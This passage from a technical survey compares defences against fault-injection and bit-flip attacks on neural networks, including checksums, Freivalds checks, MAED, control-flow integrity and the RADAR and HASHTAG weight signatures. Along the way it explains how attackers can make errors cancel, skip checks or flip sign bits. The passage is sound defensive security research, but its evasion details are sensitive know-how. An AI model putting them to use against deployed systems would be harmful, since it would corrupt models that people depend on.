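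The threshold detected every flip in the highest exponent bits of a bfloat16 number, which change the value enormously. For the lowest exponent bit, it detected between 0 and 20 per cent of flips, depending on the data. It also detected fewer flips when each sum covered more outputs. For one middle exponent bit and one type of data, detection dropped from 40 per cent to zero when a sum covered 4,096 outputs instead of 256. GPUs and similar chips usually add up 16-bit products in 32 bits and round at the end. A check before the rounding can detect errors about a thousand times smaller than a check after it. The checks made matrix multiplication take 12 per cent longer on average on Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip.

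Khosla measured the rounding differences instead of calculating them. He ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications on one GPU, collected about 80 million row checks and fitted a statistical curve to the largest differences. From the curve he set a threshold meant to give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the finished products:

| Bits flipped in a bfloat16 output | Detected, one flip | Detected, four flips |
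|---|---|---|
| High exponent bits | 83% | 100% |
| Low exponent bits | 69% | 98% |
| Sign bit | 78% | 100% |
| High fraction bits | 5% | 12% |
| Low fraction bits | 0% | 0% |

The check detected 76 per cent of single flips over both groups of exponent bits, below the 90 per cent target Khosla had set before collecting any data. Flips in the low fraction bits changed a value by at most about 3 per cent, so a network would probably tolerate most of them. Khosla also reports that an earlier version of the check, which added all the row sums into one number before comparing, missed every sign flip.

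His audit found that some exponent flips made the difference between the two sums infinite or "not a number", and that his comparison code then reported no fault. A check has to treat such values as errors.

Checksums have performed worse in tests on faulty hardware. Khosla cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which a checksum using 32-bit numbers failed to flag errors on 14 of 15 computers known to give wrong results. The errors were apparently small enough to pass as rounding. Integer networks avoid this weakness, which is a good reason to check an 8-bit network's integer sums before the device converts them to floating point.

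### Errors that an attacker chooses

A plain sum detects any errors that do not add up to zero, so an attacker can evade it by making the errors cancel. One way is to flip the same bit in two outputs, from 0 to 1 in one and from 1 to 0 in the other. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, two random flips in different 32-bit outputs cancel this way about once in 64 cases, but an attacker who can aim both flips succeeds every time. *RADAR* (2021) raises the same concern about plain sums of stored weights, and its remedy includes a secret key that determines which weights to negate before adding.

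The method of attack limits which faults can cancel each other out. The laser that Dumont and colleagues used could only turn a 0 into a 1, so every fault it causes in a sign bit lowers a weight. If the inputs are zero or positive, as they are after ReLU, these faults can only lower the total, so none can offset another. To cancel them, the attacker would have to raise other weights by hitting a different bit, which a single laser spot in a fixed position cannot do.

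Some faults could pass the check even when no errors cancel out. For example, Gaine and colleagues made a network repeat its previous answer by forcing a loop to exit early. If the checksum filter were the last one in that loop, the early exit would skip it too. Its old output would match the old outputs of the other filters, so the check would pass if all these values were still in memory. If the processor instead used the current input to compute the prediction in a separate step, the prediction would not match the old outputs.

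### Secret random multipliers

The defender can make cancellation a matter of luck by replacing the row of ones with random numbers that the attacker does not know. Before deployment, the developer draws a multiplier for each output, which together form a vector *r*, and computes the weighted column sums *s* = *r*ᵀ*W*. At runtime, the device checks that

*r*ᵀ*y* = *s**x*

With *r* = (3, 5), the example matrix has weighted column sums of 3 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 18 and 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The predicted checksum is therefore 18 × 5 + 26 × 6 = 246, which matches the correct outputs' weighted sum of 3 × 17 + 5 × 39 = 246. The wrong outputs 19 and 37, which passed the plain-sum check, give 242 and fail. They would pass only if the two multipliers in *r* were equal.

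To find the general probability of a miss, let *e* be the list of errors, meaning the actual outputs minus the correct ones. The correct outputs satisfy the identity, so the check passes exactly when

*r*₁*e*₁ + *r*₂*e*₂ + … + *r*ₘ*e*ₘ = 0

At least one error, say *e*ⱼ, is not zero. Whatever the other multipliers are, only one value of *r*ⱼ can solve this equation, namely the negated sum of the other terms divided by *e*ⱼ. If the developer draws *r*ⱼ uniformly at random from *N* possible values and the errors do not depend on it, the chance of drawing that value is at most 1/*N*. With *k* independent sets of multipliers, the chance that every set solves the equation is at most 1/*N*ᵏ.

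This is Freivalds' algorithm, which Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Ji and colleagues describe the basic version, which uses only 0 and 1 as multipliers, so each check misses a wrong product with probability at most one half.

The proof has to divide by *e*ⱼ, which works for ordinary integers and for integers modulo a prime, but not for 32-bit registers that wrap around when they overflow. In such a register, flipping the top bit causes an error of 2³¹, which wraps to zero when multiplied by an even number. The check would therefore miss this flip half the time, however large the range of multipliers.

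*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses the method to let a protected area of a processor send a network's matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU. It calculates modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, draws multipliers from about a million values and makes two checks per layer. By the paper's bound, a wrong result from a 50-layer network has a less than 1 in 22 billion chance of passing. Each check needs only one multiplication per input and one per output.

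The check takes little computation only if *s* is computed in advance. *Maverick* (2026) explains that the method saves no work for a single input vector if the device has to recompute *r*ᵀ*W*, because that takes as much work as the layer itself. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a system that draws new multipliers only after fixing the result to be checked, but this is worthwhile for products of two large matrices. A small device that handles one input at a time has to store and reuse its secret.

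Reuse gives an attacker more chances to get an error past the check. Tramèr and Boneh note that the probability of a miss grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. If the multiplier has only 256 possible values, an attacker who varies the errors and makes a thousand attempts a minute could succeed within about a minute. With the two checks Tramèr and Boneh use, a year of attempts on one layer at that rate would succeed with a probability of at most about 1 in 2,000.

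The bound holds only if the multipliers stay secret and the check runs correctly, and both conditions are harder to meet on a microcontroller. In *Slalom*, the protected area of the processor ensures both, and only the GPU can compute incorrectly. On a microcontroller, the same processor usually computes the layer and the check, so a glitch can hit either. Random multipliers make it very unlikely that an attacker's chosen errors cancel, but they don't prevent a glitch from skipping the comparison.

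Random multipliers also need a tolerance in floating point. Ji and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution and show that the chance of missing an error is zero in exact arithmetic. With rounding, a small chance remains, and it is greater for smaller errors.

Hommes and colleagues describe randomised self-reduction, another use of randomness. The device replaces an operation with several randomised versions, so an attacker has to cause consistent faults in all of them. Researchers have adapted the method to matrix multiplication and convolution on small devices.

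### Steps outside the identity

The identity covers additions and multiplications by fixed weights. It can also cover biases if the device adds their sum to the prediction. Whether a check includes them depends on the software. In the Arm library, a check on the finished accumulators would cover the biases and so detect a replaced bias like those in the experiments by Gaine and colleagues. The GPU routine that Hari and colleagues studied adds the bias after the check and the rescaling, so the check does not cover it.

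Rescaling breaks the identity because it rounds. Dividing the outputs 17 and 39 by 12 and rounding gives 1 and 3, which add up to 4, but dividing their sum, 56, by 12 and rounding gives 5. Clipping values to the 8-bit range can also break the identity. The check therefore runs before rescaling, so a corrupted scale factor can distort every output of a layer that passed.

The checksum identity does not hold for activation functions because they are non-linear. For example, applying ReLU to 5 and −3 gives 5 and 0, which sum to 5, but applying ReLU to their sum gives 2. The identity also fails for pooling layers that keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, since they are non-linear too.

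Values can also change in memory between two layers. To catch more of these changes, Hari and colleagues propose a version of the single-total check that computes the next layer's input sums in the same fused step that produces the current layer's outputs. A later change to a stored value then causes a mismatch.

Hari and colleagues put the steps outside the checksum identity at less than 1.4 per cent of the operations in ResNet18 and ResNet50, and suggest running them twice. This adds little computation and protects against random faults, which are rare and unlikely to hit the same step twice. An attacker, however, cares more about a step's effect on the answer than its share of the arithmetic. The clearest example is the final choice of class, which takes nine comparisons out of about 25 million operations in the ten-class network. A fault there can change the answer even if every layer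 has passed its check.

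## How can activation functions be checked as they run?

A device can check sigmoid and tanh by testing exact mathematical relations that they satisfy, since the checksum identity does not extend to activation functions. Ahmadi and colleagues built MAED (Mathematical Activation Error Detection) on such relations. They designed it against the attacks in *DeepLaser*, which used a laser to make a microcontroller skip instructions. The skips made the microcontroller output 1 − *σ*(*x*) instead of *σ*(*x*), reverse the sign of tanh, or output zero from ReLU.

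For sigmoid and tanh, the device computes the output *y* as usual. It then computes another quantity twice, once from *y* and once from the input *x*, and reports an error if the two results differ by more than a threshold.

### Sigmoid

The sigmoid function is *y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), so 1 − *y* = e^(−*x*) / (1 + e^(−*x*)). Dividing the first expression by the second cancels the denominators and leaves

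*y* / (1 − *y*) = 1 / e^(−*x*) = e^*x*

For *x* = 1, the correct sigmoid output is 0.731, and 0.731 / 0.269 = 2.718, which is e. If the processor skips the negation, it outputs 1 / (1 + e) = 0.269. The check then computes 0.269 / 0.731 = 0.368, which does not match 2.718. In general, the fault changes e^*x* to e^(−*x*) on one side of the comparison, so it goes undetected only if *x* is so close to zero that the output hardly changes.

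MAED saves work by computing the exponential as a series:

e^*x* = 1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + *x*³/3! + …

The series for e^(−*x*) has the same terms with alternating signs. The device therefore computes the terms once and sums them twice, with alternating signs for the function and with all plus signs for the check. A fault in one term affects both sums, but usually shifts the two sides of the comparison by different amounts. At *x* = 1, for example, an error of 0.1 in the *x*² term changes one side from 2.718 to 2.14 and the other to 2.82.

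### Tanh

For tanh, MAED computes *α* = (1 − *y*) / (1 + *y*) and compares (*α* − 1) / (*α* + 1) with (e^(−2*x*) − 1) / (e^(−2*x*) + 1). Most of this cancels. Since *α* − 1 = −2*y* / (1 + *y*) and *α* + 1 = 2 / (1 + *y*), the first expression equals −*y* for any *y*. The second is the definition of tanh with −*x* in place of *x*. The check is therefore

−*y* = tanh(−*x*)

In effect, the device computes tanh for *x* and for −*x* and tests whether the results are opposite. At *x* = 1, the correct output *y* is 0.762, and both sides of the check equal −0.762. If a fault reverses the sign of *y*, the left side becomes 0.762 and the check fails. The device could skip two divisions by negating *y* directly.

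### ReLU

ReLU takes so little computation that Ahmadi and colleagues run it a second time on the negated input. Unless *x* is zero, exactly one of *x* and −*x* is positive, so ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) equals the magnitude of *x*. MAED tests only whether this sum is zero, which should happen only when *x* is zero. It does not check that the sum equals the magnitude of *x*.

The table shows four faults in the first run of ReLU, assuming the second run is correct. The last column gives a stricter test, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), which should equal *x*.

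| Input | Correct output | Faulty output | MAED's sum | MAED's result | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Error | 0, not 5 |
| −5 | 0 | −5 | −5 + 5 = 0 | Error | −10, not −5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Pass | 3, not 5 |
| −5 | 0 | 3 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Pass | −2, not −5 |

MAED detects the forced zero from *DeepLaser* and the negative values that Gaine and colleagues let through by skipping part of ReLU. It misses most nonzero wrong outputs. The stricter test detects all four faults and needs about the same amount of work.

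### Wrong inputs

All three checks assume that the input is correct. Suppose that a fault flips the sign of *x* in memory before the function reads it, so that 1 becomes −1. Sigmoid then outputs 0.269, the same wrong value as after the skipped negation. This time the check passes, because it computes 0.368 from the output and e^(−1) = 0.368 from the input. The tanh and ReLU checks pass too, because each function computes the correct output for the corrupted input.

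Ahmadi and colleagues nevertheless say MAED has "significant robustness" against memory bit flips in the inputs to activation functions. The algebra supports this only if the bit flips during the computation, so that some steps use the old value and others use the new one.

An altered weight, a replaced bias or a layer loop that ends early also produces a wrong *x* before the activation function starts. In their own comparison of attacks, Ahmadi and colleagues list *DeepHammer* and the weight attacks of Rakin and colleagues as attacks MAED does not stop.

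### Simulated faults

To measure coverage, Ahmadi and colleagues simulated faults in the register that holds the terms of the series. They tested sigmoid, tanh and the exponential on its own, but give no coverage figures for ReLU. They ran each setting 1,000 times in 64-bit floating point, with random inputs between −3 and 3. The series had 30 terms and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁴ for sigmoid, and 40 terms and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ for tanh. They chose these values from fault-free runs to avoid false alarms from rounding.

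The simulated faults affected one to six terms by flipping bits, forcing bits to 0 or 1, skipping a term's calculation or replacing the term with a random number. Detection ranged from 89.1 per cent, when a random number replaced one term of the exponential, to 99.9 per cent, for sigmoid with five flipped bits in each of six terms. With one skipped term, the rate was 93.0 per cent for sigmoid and 92.9 per cent for tanh; with six, both exceeded 99 per cent. The single-fault figures are more relevant to defending against a careful attacker, who has no reason to inject more faults than necessary.

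Many of the missed faults may have been harmless. At *x* = 1, the last 12 of the 30 terms are each smaller than 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so skipping one neither exceeds the threshold nor affects the network. If every term were equally likely to be hit, the sigmoid check would miss about 40 per cent of single skips at this input, but the reported miss rate over all inputs is 7 per cent. Ahmadi and colleagues mention that many faults had little or no effect, but do not explain how they counted these faults. They also did not measure whether the missed faults changed a network's answers.

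These simulations also did not target the negation or the jump that the laser skipped in *DeepLaser*. The argument that MAED detects those skips relies on the algebra above, which is convincing for a single skip. The team did not inject physical faults into the protected code.

### The threshold on a small chip

The microcontroller version of the sigmoid check keeps the threshold of 10⁻¹⁴ and stores numbers in C's "double" type. A double has 64 bits on most computers, but Arduino's reference documentation says it has only 32 bits on the Uno, the board Ahmadi and colleagues used, and is no more precise there than a "float". The GCC compiler's manual lists an option for 64-bit doubles on this family of chips, which works only if the compiler's configuration allows it. Ahmadi and colleagues do not mention using this option.

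In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers near 2.718 are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Any two unequal results of that size therefore differ by at least 24 million times the threshold, so the check would accept only identical results and report ordinary rounding as a fault. Near *x* = 3, rounding *y* alone can shift *y* / (1 − *y*) by about 10⁻⁵, and rounding in the series can add more.

A looser threshold would solve this problem. With a threshold of 0.01, the check would still detect a skipped negation unless *x* was within 0.005 of zero, where the fault changes the output by at most 0.0025. But the simulated coverage figures depend on detecting much smaller errors, so they do not apply to a 32-bit version.

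### Overhead

In their abstract, Ahmadi and colleagues report an overhead of less than 1 per cent on the microcontroller and about 20 per cent more latency on an FPGA. Their detailed measurements are less uniform:

| Platform | Function | Without check | With check | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P microcontroller | Tanh | 9,933,888 cycles | 9,934,400 cycles | 0.005% |
| ATmega328P microcontroller | Sigmoid | 9,927,808 cycles | 9,940,928 cycles | 0.13% |
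| ATmega328P microcontroller | ReLU | Not given | Not given | 100% |
| Artix-7 FPGA | Sigmoid | 7 cycles | 9 cycles | 29% |
| TensorFlow, whole network | Tanh | 0.284 ms | 0.432 ms | 52% |
| TensorFlow, whole network | Sigmoid | 0.294 ms | 0.458 ms | 56% |
| TensorFlow, whole network | ReLU | 0.283 ms | 0.313 ms | 11% |

The percentages on the microcontroller are tiny because the baseline is very slow, at 9.9 million cycles, or 0.62 seconds at the chip's speed of 16 MHz. *DeepLaser*, by Breier and colleagues, reports that some activation functions took over 2,000 instructions on the same chip, which is about an eighth of a millisecond. The sigmoid check adds 13,120 cycles. If the function itself took 2,000 cycles, it would take more than seven times as long with the check.

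Ahmadi and colleagues do not state how many evaluations their baseline covers. They also do not explain why the tanh check added only 512 cycles, about 1/26 as many as the sigmoid check, even though the tanh check's formula contains more divisions.

On the FPGA, the check needed almost no extra circuitry but increased the energy per evaluation by 30 per cent. Measured latency rose by 29 per cent, although the paper's text describes it as roughly doubling, which also disagrees with the abstract.

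A more serious problem is that the circuit's series stops at *x*⁵/5!, which is too short for the input range in the simulations. At *x* = 2, it gives 7.27 for e² and 0.067 for e⁻², whose true value is 0.135. Even without a fault, the check compares 1 / 0.067 = 15 with 7.27, a difference of 7.7. If the circuit fails to negate the exponent, the difference is 7.1, so no fixed threshold could accept the correct result and reject the faulty one. Ahmadi and colleagues built the circuit to measure overhead and did not try to optimise it. However, their high coverage figures are for series of 30 or 40 terms, while the 29 per cent overhead is for a series of five.

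The TensorFlow figures are for a complete network, run on a laptop GPU, that uses sensor readings to sort jet engines into six classes by remaining life. With sigmoid or tanh, each inference took over 50 per cent longer, although Ahmadi and colleagues call the performance impact in software minimal.

### Tables instead of series

MAED saves work by reusing the terms of a series, so the computation it adds depends on whether the device computes a series. Ahmadi and colleagues write that embedded systems often do. But the Arm library that Lai and colleagues describe reads sigmoid and tanh from tables that cover inputs from −8 to 8. Before the first inference, the TensorFlow (2017) source code for small devices fills a table with one entry for each of the 256 possible input bytes, and each sigmoid or tanh then takes a single read. ReLU on quantised values needs no series, because it only limits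 the result to a permitted range.

On small chips, looking up activation values in a table is much faster than calculating them. *From Compression to Deployment (2026)* describes a network for very small microcontrollers that evaluates 4,096 activation functions for each window of sensor data. Replacing the calculations with tables made the whole program 30.5 times faster on one chip. MAED's baseline might suggest that a single evaluation takes 0.62 seconds, but at that speed the 4,096 evaluations for one window would take 42 minutes.

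Specialised hardware also tends to avoid series. According to *Apple Neural Engine (2026)*, Apple's accelerator approximates sigmoid and tanh with 32 straight segments. *Energy Efficient LSTM Accelerators for Embedded FPGAs through Parameterised Architecture Design (2026)* replaces both functions with simpler ones made of straight lines, and its version of tanh needs only two comparisons. Some microcontroller programs do calculate the functions. For example, *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers (2026)* uses a shared approximation of tanh. These cases suggest that MAED's baseline is unusual for a quantised network, but they are not a survey.

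The sigmoid identity also works poorly on 8-bit outputs. Google's specification represents sigmoid outputs in steps of 1/256. At *x* = 5, the true output is 0.9933 and the nearest step is 254/256. The check would compute 254 / 2 = 127 and compare it with e⁵ ≈ 148, so it would need a tolerance of more than 21 to accept a correct result. MAED's microcontroller code avoids large inputs by clipping them to between −3 and 3, but this caps sigmoid at 0.953 and changes the outputs of a network trained with the full function.

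The simplified tanh check suits lookup tables better. The device can read the entries for *x* and −*x* and test whether they sum to zero. For sigmoid, it can test whether *σ*(*x*) + *σ*(−*x*) = 1, which needs no exponential. Either test would allow for a small rounding difference and would usually reveal a damaged entry. One bad entry affects every neuron that uses it. Ahmadi and colleagues did not study tables, so their coverage and overhead figures do not apply to these tests.

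### Control-flow integrity

A device can also check the path a program takes instead of the values it computes. This defence, called control-flow integrity (CFI), uses a map of legal paths made before deployment. The map divides the program into basic blocks, sequences of instructions that run from start to end without a jump, and records which blocks may follow each one. At runtime, extra code or hardware checks that the program follows the map.

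*ARMORY (2021)*, a paper on simulating faults in Arm programs, describes a method that gives each block a random signature and keeps the current block's signature in a register. When the program moves from block A to block B, it combines the register with a stored number by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The stored number is the XOR of the two blocks' signatures. If A is 0101 and B is 0011, the stored number is 0110, and 0101 XOR 0110 gives 0011, B's signature. If the program reaches B from a block with signature 1001 instead, the result is 1111, and the check fails because this doesn't match B's signature.

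This method should detect the ReLU fault in *DeepLaser*. The fault skips the jump that normally takes the program past the block that writes zero, so the program runs straight into that block, a step the map does not allow. The method would miss the fault in sigmoid and tanh, which skips a negation inside a block. The program still passes through the right blocks in the right order, so the signatures match.

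*FIPAC* (Schilling, Nasahl and Mangard, 2021) excludes skips inside a block and faults in data from the attacks that its block-level scheme covers. Ahmadi and colleagues write that CFI can detect glitches that cause instruction skipping, but block-level schemes detect only skips that put the program on an illegal path. A loop that ends early may stay on a legal path, because every loop has to end at some point. Some methods count steps as the program runs, which could reveal missing repetitions, but Schilling and colleagues object that developers have to add the counters to the source code.

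FIPAC increased the running time of small embedded programs by 61 to 211 per cent. It also needs a feature of newer, larger Arm processors that the microcontrollers in the fault experiments lack. The CFI features of some commercial processors address a different threat, which *CVA6-CFI (2026)* describes as attackers who exploit software bugs to redirect a program.

To detect a skip inside a block, a device has to track every instruction, which is too slow without special hardware. Werner, Unterluggauer and colleagues (2018), in *Sponge-Based Control-Flow Protection for IoT Devices*, encrypt the program and add a decryption unit to the processor. Each instruction's correct decryption depends on all the instructions before it, so if one is missing, the following ones turn into random instructions. On a test chip, programs used 19.8 per cent more memory and ran 9.1 per cent longer. The scheme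 does not address faults in data, and developers cannot add it to an existing microcontroller.

Software can instead execute each instruction twice, so that skipping one execution does no harm. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* gives replacement sequences for almost all instructions in Arm's Thumb-2 set. Some instructions need rewriting first because repeating them would change the result. For example, negating a number twice restores the original, so the processor has to copy the number into a spare register and then write the negated copy back twice.

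This duplication made three cryptographic routines take 114 to 186 per cent more cycles and roughly tripled their code size. Protecting only the last two rounds of one routine reduced the extra cycles to 19 per cent. A developer could similarly protect only the activation functions. Unlike MAED, duplication preserves the correct result, but it is guaranteed to do so only for a single skip, not for corrupted data.

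### MAED and weight protection

Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that MAED does not protect weights directly and recommend using it with other defences. For systems with more resources, they suggest adding *DeepDyve (2020)*, which uses a smaller second network to check the first. They claim that MAED and weight protection together provide "a robust solution" for embedded networks, but they do not specify a scheme or implement one.

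The quality of the weight protection would matter a great deal, because MAED's checks don't detect incorrect inputs caused by altered weights. A device with only these two defences would also not check the multiplications and additions that compute the activation function's input from the stored weights.

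## How do signatures and cryptographic checks detect altered weights?

A device can detect an altered weight by computing a short value from its stored weights and comparing it with a reference that the developer computed before deployment. A mismatch reveals the change but does not undo it. Error-correcting codes can restore the original bits, but they need more storage. The methods below differ mainly in which changes they fail to detect and how easily an attacker can find such a change.

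### RADAR's two-bit signatures

The check in *RADAR* targets the progressive bit search of Rakin and colleagues. *RADAR* first ran that search 100 times each on ResNet20 and ResNet18, with ten flips per run. Every flip in ResNet20 and 91 per cent of those in ResNet18 hit a sign bit. Because the signature mainly has to cover sign bits, it can be very short.

The device divides each layer's weights into groups. It negates some of the weights according to a secret 16-bit key, adds up each group, and keeps two binary digits of the sum, the ones worth 256 and 128, as the group's signature. A flipped sign bit changes the sum by 128, so it always changes the digit worth 128.

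If a group contains the weights 40, −20, 5 and 12, and the key negates only the third, the sum is 40 − 20 − 5 + 12 = 27. The 256 and 128 bits of this sum are both 0 in binary, so the signature is 00. The table shows four attacks on this group.

| Bits flipped | Weights afterwards | Sum | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign bit of 40 | −88, −20, 5, 12 | −101 | 11 | Caught |
| Sign bits of −20 and 5 | 40, 108, −123, 12 | 283 | 10 | Caught |
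| Sign bits of 40 and −20 | −88, 108, 5, 12 | 27 | 00 | Missed |
| Second-highest bit of 12 | 40, −20, 5, 76 | 91 | 00 | Missed |

A plain sum would miss both pairs of sign-bit flips, because the two changes of 128 in each pair cancel. With a key whose bits are random, two sign-bit flips in one group cancel half the time, whatever their directions.

RADAR also interleaves weights, building each group from weights far apart in the layer. An attacker who doesn't know the spacing can't tell which weights share a group, and two flips in different groups each trigger an alarm. In tests on ResNet20, adding ten flips designed to cancel the original ten sharply reduced detection without interleaving but hardly changed it with interleaving.

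These tests assumed that the attacker knew neither the key nor the spacing. The key may add less protection than it appears to, because its 16 bits have to cover groups of up to 512 weights. If the device repeats the key, weights 16 places apart in a group always get the same sign. An attacker who learned the spacing but not the key could then choose pairs of weight changes that cancel each other out.

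With groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected about 96% of bit flips in ResNet18. A flip in a weight's second-highest bit changes the group's sum by 64 and goes undetected about half the time, which is enough to account for most of the misses. An attacker could target only these bits, but on ResNet20 this took about 30 flips to do as much damage as ten sign-bit flips. Adding a third bit to the signature detects flips in the second-highest bit.

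When a group of weights fails the check, RADAR sets the whole group to zero. Most weights are close to zero, so this does less harm than leaving one huge wrong value in place. The table gives accuracies with interleaving. The abstract's figure of over 69 per cent for ResNet18 after recovery is higher than any in the detailed results.

| Network | No attack | Ten flips, no defence | Ten flips, small groups | Ten flips, large groups |
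|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 90.2% | 18.0% | 81.1% (8 weights) | 61.3% (32 weights) |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 0.2% | 66.3% (128 weights) | 60.7% (512 weights) |

Zeroing weights limits the damage from bit flips, but an attacker can still lower accuracy by triggering it. Each detected flip in the last column of ResNet18 makes the device zero 512 weights, and ten flips lower accuracy by nine percentage points even though the defence worked as designed. A device with a clean copy of the weights would do better to reload it.

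RADAR's signatures for ResNet18 take up 5.6 KB. In a simulation of eight Arm Cortex-M4F cores at 1 GHz, checking them lengthened inference by 1.8 per cent for ResNet18 and 5.3 per cent for ResNet20, which used groups of eight weights. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard code for detecting transmission errors, took about five times as long as RADAR on both networks. The evaluation did not include a physical chip or physical faults.

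### HASHTAG and the choice of layers

Later in 2021, Javaheripi and Koushanfar, in *HASHTAG* (2021), proposed checking fewer layers with a better function. Their Pearson hash uses a table *T* that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. Starting from a hash *h* of zero, the device processes the weights one by one:

new *h* = *T*(*h* XOR weight)

For example, suppose weights and hashes can take only four values, and *T* maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 0, 3 and 1. For the weights 1 and 3, the first step gives *T*(0 XOR 1) = *T*(1) = 0 and the second gives *T*(0 XOR 3) = *T*(3) = 1, so the hash is 1. If a fault changes the first weight to 2, the steps give *T*(0 XOR 2) = *T*(2) = 3 and *T*(3 XOR 3) = *T*(0) = 2. The hash is now 2 instead of 1, so the check detects the fault.

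A single altered weight always changes the hash. The table maps different inputs to different outputs, so once *h* is wrong, it stays wrong as long as the remaining weights are correct. A second altered weight can restore the correct *h*, but only if it takes one particular value. In the example, changing the second weight from 3 to 0 gives *T*(3 XOR 0) = 1, and the fault goes undetected. With 8-bit weights, the chance of this happening by accident is about 1 in 256.

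To save time, the device hashes only the layers most sensitive to attack. Reversing the sign of a parameter *p* changes it by −2*p*, so the loss changes by roughly −2*p* times its slope with respect to *p*. Javaheripi and Koushanfar score each parameter by squaring the product of *p* and that slope, and score each layer by averaging its five highest parameter scores.

The bit search ran 50 times on each of six networks. Hashing one layer was enough to detect every attack on VGG11 and AlexNet. ResNet18 and ResNet20 needed two layers, ResNet34 needed three, and MobileNetV2 needed five of its 53. There were no false alarms, since an unchanged layer always gives the same hash.

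On a Jetson TX2, an embedded board with a GPU, the hashing took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 59 to 241 milliseconds for inference on the GPU. Javaheripi and Koushanfar also report a relative overhead 175 to 183 times lower than RADAR's. That comparison favors HASHTAG because it covers only seven of ResNet18's 21 layers and divides the hashing time by an inference that took 20.9 seconds on the board's CPU, against 3.3 seconds in RADAR's simulation. *AccHashtag*, the accelerated version, keeps the choice of sensitive layers but computes the hashes on a dedicated FPGA circuit while the network runs.

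Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers the device hashes, but they tested the standard search, which does not try to avoid those layers. In ResNet18, an attacker could flip bits in the other 19 layers without changing either hash. The attack might need more flips there, but the tests do not show how many.

Neither scheme detects bit flips outside the weights. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a compiled mathematics library that neural networks use. Only 85 of these changes lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, but an attacker needs just one of them. Another 148 caused crashes or time-outs. Yan and colleagues knew of one defence for compiled network programs and none for the libraries.

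### The sign-bit attack

RADAR and HASHTAG both treat the progressive bit search as the main attack to defend against. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, showed that an attacker can do similar damage without a search. Their attack flips the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one flip per convolution kernel because a second flip in the same kernel can partly undo the first. It needs no sample inputs and never runs the network. A variant runs the network once on random input to refine the choice of weights.

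In simulations, ten flips removed more than 60 per cent of the original accuracy in 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers. On an 8-bit ResNet50, the variant removed 99.4 per cent of the accuracy with one flip, while the version without a run needed eight flips for a similar result. Two flips reduced the score of Qwen3-30B, a large language model, on a set of mathematics problems from 78 per cent to zero.

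The results for 8-bit networks apply to weights stored in two's complement only if the simulation flipped the stored bit. The published algorithm negates each chosen weight, which is what a sign-bit flip does in floating point. In a two's complement byte, the flip shifts the weight by 128 steps, so 100 becomes −28 instead of −100. Because this shift is the same size for every weight, large weights are no longer the obvious targets. In the RADAR experiments, most flips hit weights between −32 and 32.

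Galil and colleagues tested the attack against three kinds of existing defence:

- Binarisation stores each weight as a single bit, so that no weight can become very large. In a binarised ResNet18, one flip removed 0.1 per cent of the accuracy, but three removed 61 per cent and ten removed 97 per cent.
- DeepNcode stores each weight as a longer codeword, and its decoder replaces a damaged codeword with the nearest valid one. The attacker can flip enough bits to reach a different valid codeword that stands for a weight of the opposite sign.
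- Weight scaling multiplies the stored weights by a constant and divides by it during inference. A reversed sign survives the division, so the defence had no effect.

All three try to limit or correct the damage. None compares the weights with a stored signature, so these tests did not cover sums like RADAR's, hashes like HASHTAG's or cryptographic codes. RADAR would probably do well, because a single sign-bit flip in a two's complement byte always changes its group's signature.

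HASHTAG looks more vulnerable. When Galil and colleagues restricted the attack to the first two layers of the classifier ShuffleNetV2, the first flip removed 93.9 per cent of the accuracy. With the attack restricted to the first layer, one flip removed 59.5 per cent and five removed 88.5 per cent. The most damaging weight was therefore in the second layer, but a device that hashed only that layer would miss a very effective attack on the first.

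The defence proposed by Galil and colleagues also protects only selected parameters. With about 1 per cent of the parameters protected, ten flips chosen by the older bit search removed at most 1.3 per cent of the accuracy of ResNet18, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They write that this stops the attack on every model they tried, but in their results MobileNetV2 still lost 44 per cent. Checking every weight avoids having to guess which ones an attacker will choose.

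*BARE-AI* (2026) monitors a chip's performance counters for unusual behaviour instead of checking signatures. Its accuracy was at least 93.8 per cent against attacks designed to keep those counters normal. *SANAI* (2026) embeds parity bits in the weights and uses a key to control their repair, but the paper does not claim a cryptographic guarantee.

### Encryption without authentication

Some devices already encrypt their stored weights to prevent copying. Whether this also stops an attacker from making useful changes to weights they cannot read depends on how the cipher links its blocks together. Deligiannis, Cantoro and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Integration of Reliability and Security Mechanisms*, tested five ways of using AES, the standard cipher, which works on 16-byte blocks.

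In counter mode, a common way to encrypt memory, the device combines each weight with a secret string of bits by XOR. If a bit flips in the encrypted weight, the same bit flips in the decrypted one. An attacker who knows where a weight is stored can therefore flip its sign bit without knowing the key. Counter mode and a similar method detected no more faults than unencrypted storage did.

In two other encryption modes, one flipped bit scrambles a whole block and alters one bit of a neighbouring block. This usually led to more wrong classifications, because the device could not reliably detect the scrambled weights. The fifth mode, propagating cipher block chaining (PCBC), scrambles every block from the fault to the end of the data. The data ends with padding, a few bytes with a known pattern that fill the last block, so the device can look for a fault by checking whether the padding is intact.

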